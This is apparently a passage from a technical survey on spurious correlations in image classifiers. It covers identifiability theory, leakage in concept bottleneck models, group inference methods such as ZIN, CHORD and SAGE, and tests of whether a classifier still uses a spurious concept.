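A network can learn concepts that fit its training domains but don't correspond to any real property of the images. A property is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as a different scale. Several theorems specify when data from multiple domains make a property identifiable.

In *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023) assume that hidden variables generate each image, and that only some of these variables have a stable distribution across domains. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and require some of the compressed features to have the same distribution in every domain. Under their assumptions, those features depend only on the stable variables.

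A weaker requirement is that the features have the same minimum and maximum in every domain. Suppose the slant of a digit ranges from 0 to 1 in both domains, while its colour ranges from 0 to 0.5 in the first and from 0 to 1 in the second. The requirement allows the feature "slant" but excludes "slant plus colour", which has a maximum of 1.5 in the first domain and 2 in the second.

The proofs can require many domains. If random pairs of unstable variables change from one domain to the next, the guarantee for 10 hidden variables at 95% confidence requires about 1,000 domains. Assuming only stable ranges, the number grows as 2^(d+1) for d variables, or about 2,000 for 10. Further assumptions about the shape of the ranges reduce it to d.

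In experiments, the method worked with far fewer domains. With 16 domains and 32 hidden variables mixed linearly, the learned features explained up to 97% of the variance of the stable variables and only 4% of the variance of the unstable ones. On generated images of balls, the best results were around 82% and 20%, so the method separated the two kinds of variables less completely when it started from pixels.

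These theorems don't use class labels, so a feature counts as "stable" if its distribution is the same in every domain, even if its link with the label changes. The method therefore has the same weaknesses as CORAL and adversarial alignment. It would keep colour in Colored MNIST and reject genuine signs of a disease that is more common at some hospitals than others.

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, show that 30 earlier results of this kind are special cases of one theorem. The theorem's central condition is that a feature cannot be stable, in the chosen sense, if it depends on any variable outside the stable set. The earlier example of two bird websites, where "water minus grey sky" looked stable, violates an analogous condition.

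### Recovering only the concepts of interest

An analyst who wants five concepts doesn't need to recover every hidden cause of an image. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define a simple concept as a direction a in the space of hidden variables. The images in which the concept has strength b are those with

a·z = b

The data consist of one general collection and several filtered versions of it. For the concept "red", the analyst keeps mostly images of dark red objects. The filtering can be imprecise. If the filtered collections are diverse enough, n + 2 datasets suffice to recover n such concepts, up to a shift and a change of scale. Most earlier guarantees require at least as many datasets as hidden dimensions. With 768 hidden dimensions, they would require at least 768 datasets to recover five concepts, rather than 7.

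The reduction comes from leaving everything outside the five directions undetermined. The theorem applies equally to the concepts of water and beaks, so the analyst still has to decide which recovered concepts the label should depend on.

Domains can also be different kinds of measurement. Sturma, Drton and colleagues (2023), in *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning*, consider cells that a laboratory can photograph or sequence, but not both, because each procedure destroys the cell. They give conditions under which one can provably distinguish hidden variables that affect both kinds of data from those that affect only one.

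Each result depends on assumptions that ordinary data can violate.

| Result | Assumptions in plain words | Data that would break them |
|---|---|---|
| Stable distributions (Ahuja and colleagues) | Every hidden variable leaves a trace in the image; no unstable variable influences a stable one; unstable variables change one or two at a time | Photographs with the beak out of view; plumage that depends on a season that varies between domains; hospitals that differ in scanners, patients and staff all at once |
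| Stable ranges (Ahuja and colleagues) | Stable variables reach the same extremes in every domain; the ranges of the others shift enough | Small samples, where one unusual image sets the maximum |
| Chosen concepts (Rajendran and colleagues) | Each concept is one direction; all datasets are filtered versions of the same collection | Photographs and sketches; clinics with different patients |
| Shared variables (Sturma and colleagues) | All relations are linear; each variable has its own asymmetric noise | Measurement errors that follow a bell curve |

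### Leakage through the concept scores

Earlier examples showed concept scores that carry information beyond their concept, a problem known as leakage. Leakage can occur even when the detector looks perfect. Suppose the score for "webbed feet" is 0.97 for webbed feet on water and 0.91 for webbed feet on land. Both round to "present", but the label predictor can use the difference to infer the background.

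*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. A CBM's loss rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise anything else the score contains. The paper's minimal CBM adds that penalty, with strength γ. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. If every image with webbed feet scores almost exactly 3, the scores vary too little to encode the background.

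To measure leakage, they left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about these properties the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts already removed. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a minimal CBM at its highest γ. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects, CUB contains pictures of birds, and AwA2 contains pictures of other animals.

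| Dataset | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, minimal CBM | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two tasks were to name an object's shape from concepts that barely predict it. A model using only these concepts can't do this well, so the ordinary CBM's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from leakage. Its concept scores even carried information useless for the task, such as the orientation of the scene in Shapes3D. The penalty reduced leakage less on ordinary photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it left nearly all of it.

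Almudévar and colleagues also tested concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a mixture of two vectors, as CUDA does. On MPI3D and CIFAR-10, these models leaked more information than a standard network with no concepts. CUDA's discriminator should remove leaked information only if the information's frequency differs between the source and the target, as it probably does for the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

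A simpler precaution is to round every score to yes or no before predicting the label. The evidence on this is mixed. Sinha and Zhang cite an earlier finding that binary scores leak more than graded ones. But in tests by Almudévar and colleagues, two extensions of rounding reached only 24% accuracy on MPI3D and 30% on Shapes3D. These results were close to the minimal CBM's, so little extra information reached their label predictors. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.97 and 0.91 in the example above, but it would not help if water made the detector find webbed feet that aren't there.

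Leakage also undermines human corrections. When the researchers replaced several of an ordinary CBM's scores with the correct values, its error sometimes rose because the replacement also overwrote the extra information that the label predictor relied on. With a low or medium γ, corrections helped the minimal CBM more than the other models, except on AwA2, where all the models leaked little and behaved similarly.

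Sinha and Zhang describe another remedy, which is to carry the missing information through additional unlabeled concepts or a direct connection from the image to the label. This protects accuracy and makes the named scores less likely to encode that information, but the new path can carry information about a spurious background as easily as about a genuine feature. An analyst who adds such a path should measure how much accuracy depends on it by switching it off in each domain separately.

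They also report a check that needs no new training, which is to hide the part of the image that contains a concept and see whether the concept's score changes. In a 2024 experiment of this kind, CBMs still gave definite values to concepts that were completely hidden. If the "beak" score stays the same when the beak is hidden, it must come from elsewhere in the picture, and hiding other regions one at a time can show where.

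## What can be done with data from one domain

An analyst's only dataset may mix examples from several domains, with no record of which hospital, website or year each example came from. To apply IRM, an algorithm would first have to sort the examples into domains, but the inputs and labels alone do not determine how to sort them.

### Two histories behind the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with the pooled training data of Colored MNIST. Shape and colour both agree with the label on 63.75% of the images, colour alone on 21.25%, shape alone on 11.25%, and neither on 3.75%. Two different ways of generating the data produce exactly these proportions.

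| History | Concept | Agreement in domain 1 | Agreement in domain 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Colour is spurious in history A, and shape is spurious in history B. An algorithm given only the pooled images has the same input in both cases, so it returns the same classifier. That classifier relies on a spurious concept in at least one history unless it ignores both shape and colour. More images would not help. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any process of the kind they consider, another process produces the same data from different invariant features.

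They then built a second dataset that follows history B and trained several methods on both datasets. In each test domain, the spurious concept matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Domain labels | Test accuracy, history A | Test accuracy, history B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) first trains a classifier with ERM. It then divides the examples into groups that maximise this classifier's invariance penalty, and trains a new classifier on those groups. In effect, it assumes that whatever ERM relies on is spurious. ERM relies mainly on colour in both datasets, so EIIL discards colour in both, which is correct only for history A.

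Any method that uses a single dataset needs some knowledge or assumption beyond the inputs and labels. It can fail if that knowledge or assumption is wrong or shares the dataset's bias.

### Variables recorded with the examples

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses extra information about each example, such as its date or location. It learns a function that assigns examples to K environments, two by default, from this information alone. The penalty on the classifier is

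Σₖ (loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of the best classifier for environment k)

The assignment function tries to make this penalty large, while the classifier tries to make it small by dropping concepts whose link to the label varies. ZIN finds the invariant features if the extra information meets two conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, the extra information reveals nothing more about the label.
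- For every spurious feature, some division based on the extra information changes the feature's link to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, and under similar assumptions necessary, when the classifier chooses among separate features. If the images in history A had dates, with all of domain 1 from spring and all of domain 2 from autumn, the date would meet both conditions, because dividing the images by season would show that colour's reliability changes and shape's does not.

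An algorithm that can assign each example to any environment could go wrong by choosing a division that makes colour look perfectly stable. It could put the images whose shape agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in another. Shape would then agree with the label 100% of the time in the first and never in the second, while colour would agree 85% of the time in both. EIIL gives each example its own weight, so its design does not rule out such a division.

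In a simulation where the spurious link weakened halfway through the period, ZIN used only the time of each example and reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test domain. IRM reached 85.5% when given the true periods, and ERM reached 57.3%. The division ZIN learns can also be better than one made by hand. In a test on house prices, ZIN used the year of construction and had a mean squared error of 0.33 on newer houses, compared with 0.45 for IRM with ten-year periods.

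ZIN's accuracy depends on which extra information it uses. When models trained on other continents classified land cover in Africa, ERM was 58.3% accurate, ZIN with climate data 62.5%, and ZIN with coordinates 66.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result with climate data to a violation of the first condition, since climate itself helps predict land cover.

In another experiment, classifiers learned to recognise smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious concept. The worst test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. ZIN used other annotations of the faces, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", and its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. One of the seven was "high cheekbones", which may violate the first condition, since smiling lifts the cheeks.

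### Splits inferred from errors and clusters

If no such variable exists, an analyst can look at the mistakes of a biased model, which should include many examples from the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how many. Suppose the spurious concept agrees with the label in a share ρ of the examples, and the model's prediction follows that concept except in a share ε of cases. The share of its errors that come from the rare groups is

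(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For Waterbirds, ρ is 0.95. If ε is 0.02, about 72% of the errors come from the rare groups, which make up only 5% of the data. If ε is 0.2, that share falls to 17%. The approach therefore works only if the model relies almost entirely on the spurious concept. Training must also stop before the model memorises the exceptions.

JTT (just train twice) trains a second time with extra weight on the examples that an early model misclassified. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% when the analyst tunes it with group labels on a validation set. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, quote 40.6% for JTT without those labels, which is lower than their ERM result of 44.6%. Much of JTT's worst-group accuracy therefore came from tuning with group labels, even though JTT didn't train on them.

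Garg and colleagues use the errors to build a tree. They send the examples their network classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch, then train separate outputs for the two branches. The hard branch for waterbirds captured 74% of waterbirds on land, while the easy branch kept 90% of waterbirds on water. But waterbirds on water are so much more common in the training set that they can still make up most of the hard branch. At these rates, it would receive about 42 waterbirds on land and up to 111 on water.

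Clustering is the other common way to infer groups. DISC forms its environments from clusters, and GEORGE (2020) trains to improve performance on the worst cluster instead of the worst group. Luo and colleagues measured how well clusters of CLIP representations match the known spurious concepts. Their measure, purity, is the share of images whose spurious concept is the most common one in their cluster. The last column below shows what the purity would be if each class formed a single cluster.

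| Dataset | Clusters | Purity | Purity with one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| MetaShift | 113 | 72.5% | 63.2% |

The clusters separated men from women in CelebA very well. On the other two datasets, they were only moderately better than a trivial grouping, and having many small clusters raises purity by itself. Clusters also depend on the representation. GEORGE, which clusters the ERM network's representations, reached a worst-group accuracy of only 53.7% on CelebA and 76.2% on Waterbirds.

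### Testing several proposed splits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, combine proposals from several representations and test each one on the network that needs correcting. Their method, CHORD, works as follows:

1. Compute the representation of every image with the biased network and with several other pretrained networks. Each set of representations is called a view.
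2. In each view, find the average representation of each class. Split the class into ordinary images, which are closer to their own class's average, and outliers, which are closer to another's.
3. For each split, return to the biased network's representation and shrink the features that differ between ordinary images and outliers.
4. Keep an outlier only if the biased network's own view also marked it as one and the shrinking moves it back to its labeled class.
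5. Retrain the final layer on equal numbers of retained outliers and ordinary images, drawing outliers more often if several views support them.

A waterbird in a forest, for example, may start closer to the average landbird. If the split mostly reflects backgrounds, step 3 weakens the features for trees and water, and the bird moves back towards the waterbirds. An outlier caused by a wrong label is less likely to move back.

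On CelebA, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 89.1%, compared with 84.3% for a version that used only the biased network's view. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 71.4%, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6%. In recordings of acted emotions, the worst-group result improved whether Li and colleagues grouped the speakers by sex, race, age or a combination, even though training used none of these labels.

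The outside knowledge comes from the pretrained networks, and the CelebA experiment uses six. A network that shares the background bias can be useful because it makes a waterbird on land stand out. A network that organises images by something irrelevant is more of a problem. When Li and colleagues replaced all six networks' splits with random ones, worst-group accuracy fell to 75.3%, well below the result without extra views.

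CHORD also cannot resolve the ambiguity between the two histories. It treats a typical image of a class as evidence of bias and an atypical one as a correction. In history B, most atypical images would be those whose colour does not match the label because of noise, so CHORD would probably wrongly discard colour, as EIIL did.

### Concept images chosen by a person

An analyst who suspects that a particular concept is spurious can describe it with pictures. Yang, Liu and colleagues do this in Concept DRO (*Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, 2024). They train a network with ERM and generate 50 images of land and 50 of water with Stable Diffusion. They use the network's representations of these images to compute a CAV that points from water to land. They then score every bird photograph by its similarity to the CAV and divide the scores into two clusters,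 which serve as background labels for Group DRO.

Concept DRO beat methods that use no group labels by up to 12.6 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 33.1 on CelebA. On both datasets, it came within a point of correct-n-contrast (CnC), which needs group labels for tuning. Avoiding those labels can save a lot of work, since CelebA has about 20,000 validation images to label.

However, Yang and colleagues already knew which concept was spurious. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images of bamboo trees, broadleaf trees, ocean and lakes because these are the backgrounds in Waterbirds. An analyst with a new dataset would first have to find the suspect concept and the form it takes.

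The generated images could also have the same bias as the dataset. If generated pictures of lakes often include ducks, the CAV will partly separate waterbirds from landbirds, and a waterbird in a forest might get the label "water".

CoBalT (2024) discovers recurring concepts in the images, without needing a person to name them, and balances how often they appear in training. Since nobody marks which concepts are genuine, the result depends on whether the discovery step separates birds from their backgrounds.

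### Domains described in words

An analyst can also use language to describe a domain without having any images from it. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to concept bottleneck models built on CLIP. Each concept score is the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and of a phrase such as "red color". A linear layer with weights W predicts the class from these scores.

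The method, called LanCE, adds a penalty to the training of this layer:

1. Ask a language model, GPT-3.5, for 200 short descriptions of visual domains, such as "clipart illustrations" and "3D renders".
2. For each domain and class, subtract one text representation from another, for example Δ = T("a sketch of an apple") − T("a photo of an apple"), where T is CLIP's text encoder.
3. Multiply Δ by the representation of each concept. The resulting vector a estimates how much each concept score would change if the photograph became a sketch.
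4. Train W to minimise the classification loss plus λ times the average of |W·a| over all domains and classes.

The penalty is zero when W is perpendicular to every a, because the predicted changes in the concept scores then do not affect any class score. Suppose that turning a photograph into a sketch lowers the score for "red" by 0.20 and the score for "round" by 0.02. With a weight of 2 on each, the score for "apple" falls by 0.44. With weights of 0.5 and 3.5, it falls by only 0.17, so the penalty is smaller for a classifier that relies more on shape. Weights of 1 and −10 would reduce the change to zero because the two effects cancel, but such cancellation is less likely to work for many domains and classes at once.

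This resembles the penalty on a CAV described earlier, except that the direction comes from text instead of example images. The method assumes that differences between texts correspond to differences between images. To check this, Zeng and colleagues subtracted the average representation of photographs from that of sketches or sculptures and used a captioning program to describe the difference. The captions mostly contained words for style, such as "sketch" and "sculpture", and for the background, such as "white".

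The table shows accuracy before and after adding the penalty. All models were trained only on photographs. People wrote the concepts for some models, and a language model wrote them for the others. The last column shows CLIP's accuracy when it matches images to class names without further training.

| New domain | Who wrote the concepts | Photographs | New domain | CLIP alone, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
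| Paintings of birds | People | 78.5% → 78.7% | 50.5% → 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Paintings of birds | Language model | 81.9% → 82.3% | 56.2% → 59.6% | 52.8% |
| Clipart of animals | People | 95.7% → 95.7% | 81.9% → 83.7% | 90.3% |
| Clipart of animals | Language model | 97.1% → 97.3% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 90.3% |
| Sculptures of animals | People | 96.7% → 96.8% | 70.4% → 75.8% | 82.1% |
| Sculptures of animals | Language model | 97.4% → 98.1% | 74.6% → 80.0% | 82.1% |
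| 3D models of vehicles | People | 92.2% → 92.6% | 60.6% → 63.5% | 66.3% |
| 3D models of vehicles | Language model | 99.9% → 99.9% | 63.2% → 68.0% | 66.3% |

The penalty improved accuracy in every new domain by 1.8 to 5.4 points without lowering it on photographs. But CLIP alone did better in five of the eight rows. In those cases, training on photographs had removed some of CLIP's robustness, and the penalty restored only part of it.

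The gain depends on which domains the list contains. Zeng and colleagues removed the descriptions related to the test domain, such as "statue" for sculptures, and repeated the tests with the language model's concepts. Between 38% and 58% of the improvement remained. A longer list is more likely to include something relevant, but the improvement slowed after about 20 descriptions, and 100 were enough for good results. Adding more descriptions of the same kind helps little, and the same is true of real domains.

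A simpler alternative is to ask the language model only for concepts that all domains share. This helped only in some cases. Zeng and colleagues suggest that even shared concepts look different across domains. For example, a deer's antlers may be realistic in a photograph and exaggerated in a cartoon.

LanCE relies on CLIP to separate the domain from the class, which may be harder for backgrounds than for artistic styles. To remove a water background, an analyst might subtract CLIP's embedding of "a waterbird on a lake" from its embedding of "a waterbird in a forest". If CLIP associates forests with landbirds, the difference will partly reflect the type of bird, and the penalty will suppress information about the class. Zhao and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 38% for CLIP on Waterbirds, which suggests that this risk is real. The benchmarks in the table test changes of style,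 so they provide little evidence about it.

### Using an image generator to mark the important parts

*TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2024) also starts with a list from GPT-3.5, but this one contains the distinctive parts of each class, such as a cat's whiskers, ears and eyes. The method generates one image per class with Stable Diffusion, uses the generator's internal attention to locate each part, and then finds the matching regions in the real training photographs. The result is a map of every part in every photograph without manual labeling.

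TIDE trains the classifier to recognise these parts and rely on the right regions of the image. A contrastive loss pulls together the features of the same part in a photograph and an altered copy, and pushes the features of different parts apart. TIDE also stores the average features of each part. If the features of a new image's parts do not match the stored ones for the predicted class, TIDE masks the region behind that prediction and predicts again, up to ten times.

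The PACS dataset contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. TIDE was trained on one of these styles and tested on the other three.

| Training method | Average accuracy in new styles |
|---|---|
| Class labels only | 49.4% |
| With part labels | 49.7% |
| With part labels and the correct regions | 49.9% |
| With the contrastive loss as well | 73.7% |
| With correction of new images as well | 80.0% |

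Training the network to base its predictions on the right regions added almost nothing by itself. The large gain came from making the features of each part consistent across altered copies. Correction then added about 6 points. When TIDE was trained on photographs and tested on sketches, it flagged its prediction as possibly wrong for 28% of the images, and its final prediction was correct for about half of those.

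TIDE depends on the language model to list whiskers, and not sofas, as features of cats. If the model listed "water" as a distinctive feature of waterbirds, TIDE would train the classifier to use that spurious concept. TIDE also keeps only the parts that an ordinary classifier, trained on the same photographs, already relies on. If that classifier relies mostly on the sofa, TIDE could discard useful parts of the cat.

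### Generating the missing examples

A generator can also create the rare combinations directly, such as waterbirds in forests. But simply generating more images of each class can lower worst-group accuracy. It fell from 73.2% to 70.5% when Luo and colleagues added ordinary Stable Diffusion images of waterbirds and landbirds to the Waterbirds training set. A likely reason is that Stable Diffusion, like the training set, usually puts waterbirds near water.

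Luo and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses the clusters of CLIP representations described above to direct the generator. They give each cluster its own artificial word and fine-tune Stable Diffusion to associate that word with the cluster's photographs, so nobody has to name what the cluster shows. Two of the clusters in Waterbirds had only 25 photographs each and turned out to contain birds on the unusual background.

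SAGE generates extra training images, mostly for the smaller clusters. It also creates a separate set with equal numbers of images from each group of similar clusters and retrains the final layer on it. The table shows how much each step contributes to worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With ordinary generated images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
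| With generated images for small clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Original images, final layer retrained on balanced generated set | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Retraining the final layer accounts for most of the gain, particularly on CelebA, but is sensitive to the size of the generated set. With only two images for each group of clusters, retraining lowered the worst-group accuracy on MetaShift to 62.6%. On the ISIC skin lesions, SAGE reached an AUROC of 57.8%, compared with 55.1% for DISC, but the difference is smaller than the variation between SAGE's runs.

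SAGE still needs the dataset to include some photographs of the underrepresented combinations. If every waterbird were on water, no cluster would contain waterbirds on land, and the generator would have no examples of that combination to learn from.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) avoids this limit by repainting backgrounds. One program locates the bird and another traces its outline. A generator then fills the rest of the picture with an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape or a forest. The network first learns to give similar representations to the same bird on different backgrounds. The classifier is then trained with group DRO.

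This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.6% for Group DRO alone, a difference within the variation between runs. Without the first round, it reached 89.6%, so adding repainted images to the training data did not by itself improve on Group DRO. The advantage was larger on MetaShift, where the method reached 81.7%, compared with 67.1%.

A person provides most of the outside knowledge here. Yadav and colleagues use group labels in training and validation, and their prompts name the known spurious backgrounds. Repainting would not remove a bias in the part of the image it preserves. It also needs a clear boundary between the object and the spurious concept, so it would not suit a concept like gender in CelebA.

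### Comparing results on Waterbirds

Most of these methods have results on Waterbirds, but they differ in the labels and images they use.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Use of group labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63% to 73% | None |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | None |
| Tree of easy and hard examples | 88.0% | None |
| SAGE | 89.5% | None |
| CHORD | 93.1% | None, but it retrains on the validation images |
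| JTT | 86.7% | Tuning |
| EIIL | 87.3% | Tuning |
| CnC | 88.5% | Tuning |
| Group DRO | 90% to 92% | Training and tuning |
| Repainted backgrounds | 92.5% | Training and tuning |

The results for ERM alone differ by about 10 points between papers, so a difference of one or two points between methods from different papers is weak evidence that one method is better.

CHORD's lead may also come partly from the data it uses. It finds its splits and retrains the final layer on the validation images, where half the birds of each class are on water and half on land, so the link between bird and background is already absent from the data used for the correction. SAGE does not use the validation images. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the final layer on a group-balanced selection of them, reaches 92% to 93%.

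CelebA provides a fairer comparison because blond men make up about 0.9% of both its training and validation images. CHORD's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 89.1%, compared with 86.1% for the tree and 85.7% for SAGE.

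## Testing whether the classifier has stopped using the concept

A high worst-group accuracy is only one piece of evidence that a classifier no longer relies on a concept. A fuller test plan has five steps:

1. Measure accuracy separately for each group.
2. Measure accuracy on a domain that played no part in training or tuning.
3. Measure accuracy on data where the concept's link to the label is reversed.
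4. Change only the concept in individual inputs and measure how the prediction changes.
5. Train a probe to predict the concept from the representation.

The analyst should run every test on the original ERM classifier too, because the results for the corrected one mean little without a comparison.

### Accuracy in each group

Suppose an analyst tries to remove the water background from a bird classifier and tests it on 1,000 photographs with these invented results.

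| Group | Photographs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 414 (92%) | 432 (96%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 35 (70%) | 28 (56%) |
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 414 (92%) | 432 (96%) |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 37 (74%) | 36 (72%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90.0%) | 928 (92.8%) |

Average accuracy rises by 2.8 points while worst-group accuracy falls by 14. The classifier gets 36 more photographs right in the common groups and 8 fewer in the rare ones, so it probably relies on the background more than before.

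This also happens with real data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on CelebA without using group labels. JTT, which trains twice, had higher average accuracy than ERM (95.9% against 95.0%) but lower worst-group accuracy (48.3% against 57.6%).

Small groups make the worst-group accuracy uncertain. If the classifier gets 35 of 50 photographs right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%. A report should give the size of each group and the variation between training runs.

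A group can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, waterbirds on land might be partly hidden by branches. And the test covers only labeled concepts. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any problem with several groups has at least one group for which, if Group DRO omits it, either ERM already minimises the worst loss over the remaining groups, or some Group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

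They also tuned methods on heart patients' records using only age groups, then tested them on every combination of age and sex. ERM was 91.1% accurate on the worst combination and IRM only 44.8%, although IRM had reached 89.9% when tuned without group labels. The drop may partly reflect unstable training, but it shows that tuning on some of the relevant groups does not ensure high accuracy on the others.

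### Accuracy on a held-out domain

Testing on a held-out domain can reveal that a classifier relies on concepts nobody thought to label. But accuracy on that domain can also improve while the classifier still uses the spurious concept.

Suppose the background matches the bird in 80% of the photographs on a new website. The old classifier is 90% accurate on those photographs and 60% accurate on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. A network with better features is 96% accurate when the background matches and still 60% accurate when it doesn't, so its overall accuracy is 88.8%. Its OOD accuracy is almost 5 points higher than the old classifier's, but the accuracy gap between matching and misleading backgrounds has grown from 30 points to 36.

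A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the new website may have blurrier photographs or more species that are hard to tell apart. The analyst has to divide the held-out domain into groups as well to find out whether the concept is responsible.

### Accuracy with the link reversed

If nothing changes except how often the concept agrees with the label, the group accuracies already determine the result of a reversal. Let A be the accuracy on photographs with a fitting background, C the accuracy on those with a misleading one, and q the share with a fitting background. Then

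accuracy = qA + (1 − q)C

In the invented test above, A is 92% and C is 72% before the attempted removal, and 96% and 64% after it.

| Share with a fitting background | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 67.2% |

If both kinds of photograph are equally difficult, a classifier that ignores the background has the same accuracy in every row. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a variant of Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training, ERM's accuracy approached 99% on the training data and fell to 14% on data with the link reversed. A classifier that could use only shape stayed near 85% on both.

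The analyst needs results with the link intact, absent and reversed, because a classifier can do well on reversed data while still using the concept. A classifier that treats water as evidence for a landbird, as some did after LEACE, does especially well when most waterbirds are on land. The clinical experiments in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) include a reference model with exceptionally high accuracy on the reversed data. It relied completely on the reversed link and would have failed elsewhere.

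The formula doesn't replace new data if the concept looks different elsewhere or the original collection contains no counterexamples. In *SpurBreast* (2025), networks learned to classify breast MRI scans from training sets in which the scanner's magnetic field strength or the image's vertical alignment correlated with the label. Validation accuracy reached nearly 100% within a few epochs, while test accuracy stayed around 50%. With ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery as the spurious concept, test accuracy remained above 70%. The harm therefore depends on the concept, and an analyst can't assume that a test with one concept covers another.

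### Editing only the concept

The most direct evidence that a classifier uses a concept comes from editing that concept in an input and comparing the predictions before and after. For example, an analyst can change the background behind a bird without changing the bird. The edit must not change the correct label. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person holding an umbrella in bright sunlight, where the answer to a question about the weather should be "sunny" with or without the umbrella.

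Three measurements are useful: the share of predictions that change class, the average change in the predicted probability, and the average size of that change regardless of direction. If adding water raises the probability of "waterbird" by 0.2 in half the photographs and lowers it by 0.2 in the others, the average change is zero but the average size is 0.2. Separate results for each class are useful for the same reason. In the actor-name experiment, errors on positive and negative reviews partly cancelled.

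An edit can leave traces that themselves affect the prediction. To help detect this, the analyst can run a control by using the same program to replace one forest with another, then subtracting the effect of that edit from the effect of adding water. Even then, the result covers only the versions of the concept in the test, so a classifier that ignores a generated lake might still respond to a real harbour.

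The opposite edit removes the genuine evidence. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) removes the images from the inputs of multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images, and tests whether the models can still choose the better answer. Accuracy without images was high on data like the training set but poor elsewhere, which revealed shortcuts in the text. However, success without the image shows only that the text is enough for a prediction, and the model might still use the image when it has one.

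### What a probe can show

A probe can succeed even if the classifier doesn't use the concept. In the Waterbirds training set, a probe can predict the background of 95% of the images from the type of bird alone. Training the probe separately on waterbirds and on landbirds prevents this. But even if the representation contains information about the background beyond the type of bird, the final layer may give it no weight.

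A classifier may still use the concept even if a probe fails to detect it. Suppose two entries in a middle layer are each 1 or −1, and the photograph contains water exactly when they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe does no better than guessing, but a later layer can easily compare the two entries. Linear guardedness has the same limit, because it rules out only linear predictions.

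In amnesic probing, researchers instead project out the concept and treat a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the classifier was using it. Kumar and colleagues show that projecting out a probe's direction can lower accuracy even if the classifier never used the concept, because the probe can also pick up task features.

A probe is still useful for finding the layer where a concept becomes easy to read. It is also the right test when the aim is to stop other programs from recovering a sensitive concept. Edits and group accuracies are better evidence of what a classifier uses.

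### How model selection decides the ranking

Most removal methods have settings such as the strength of a penalty or the number of training epochs. The data that an analyst uses to choose them can matter more than the choice of method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made this point in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), which argues that an algorithm needs a strategy for model selection. There are three common options:

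- **Tuning on the training domains.** The analyst sets aside some examples from each training domain and chooses the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This needs no extra data, but it favours a shortcut that works in all the training domains.
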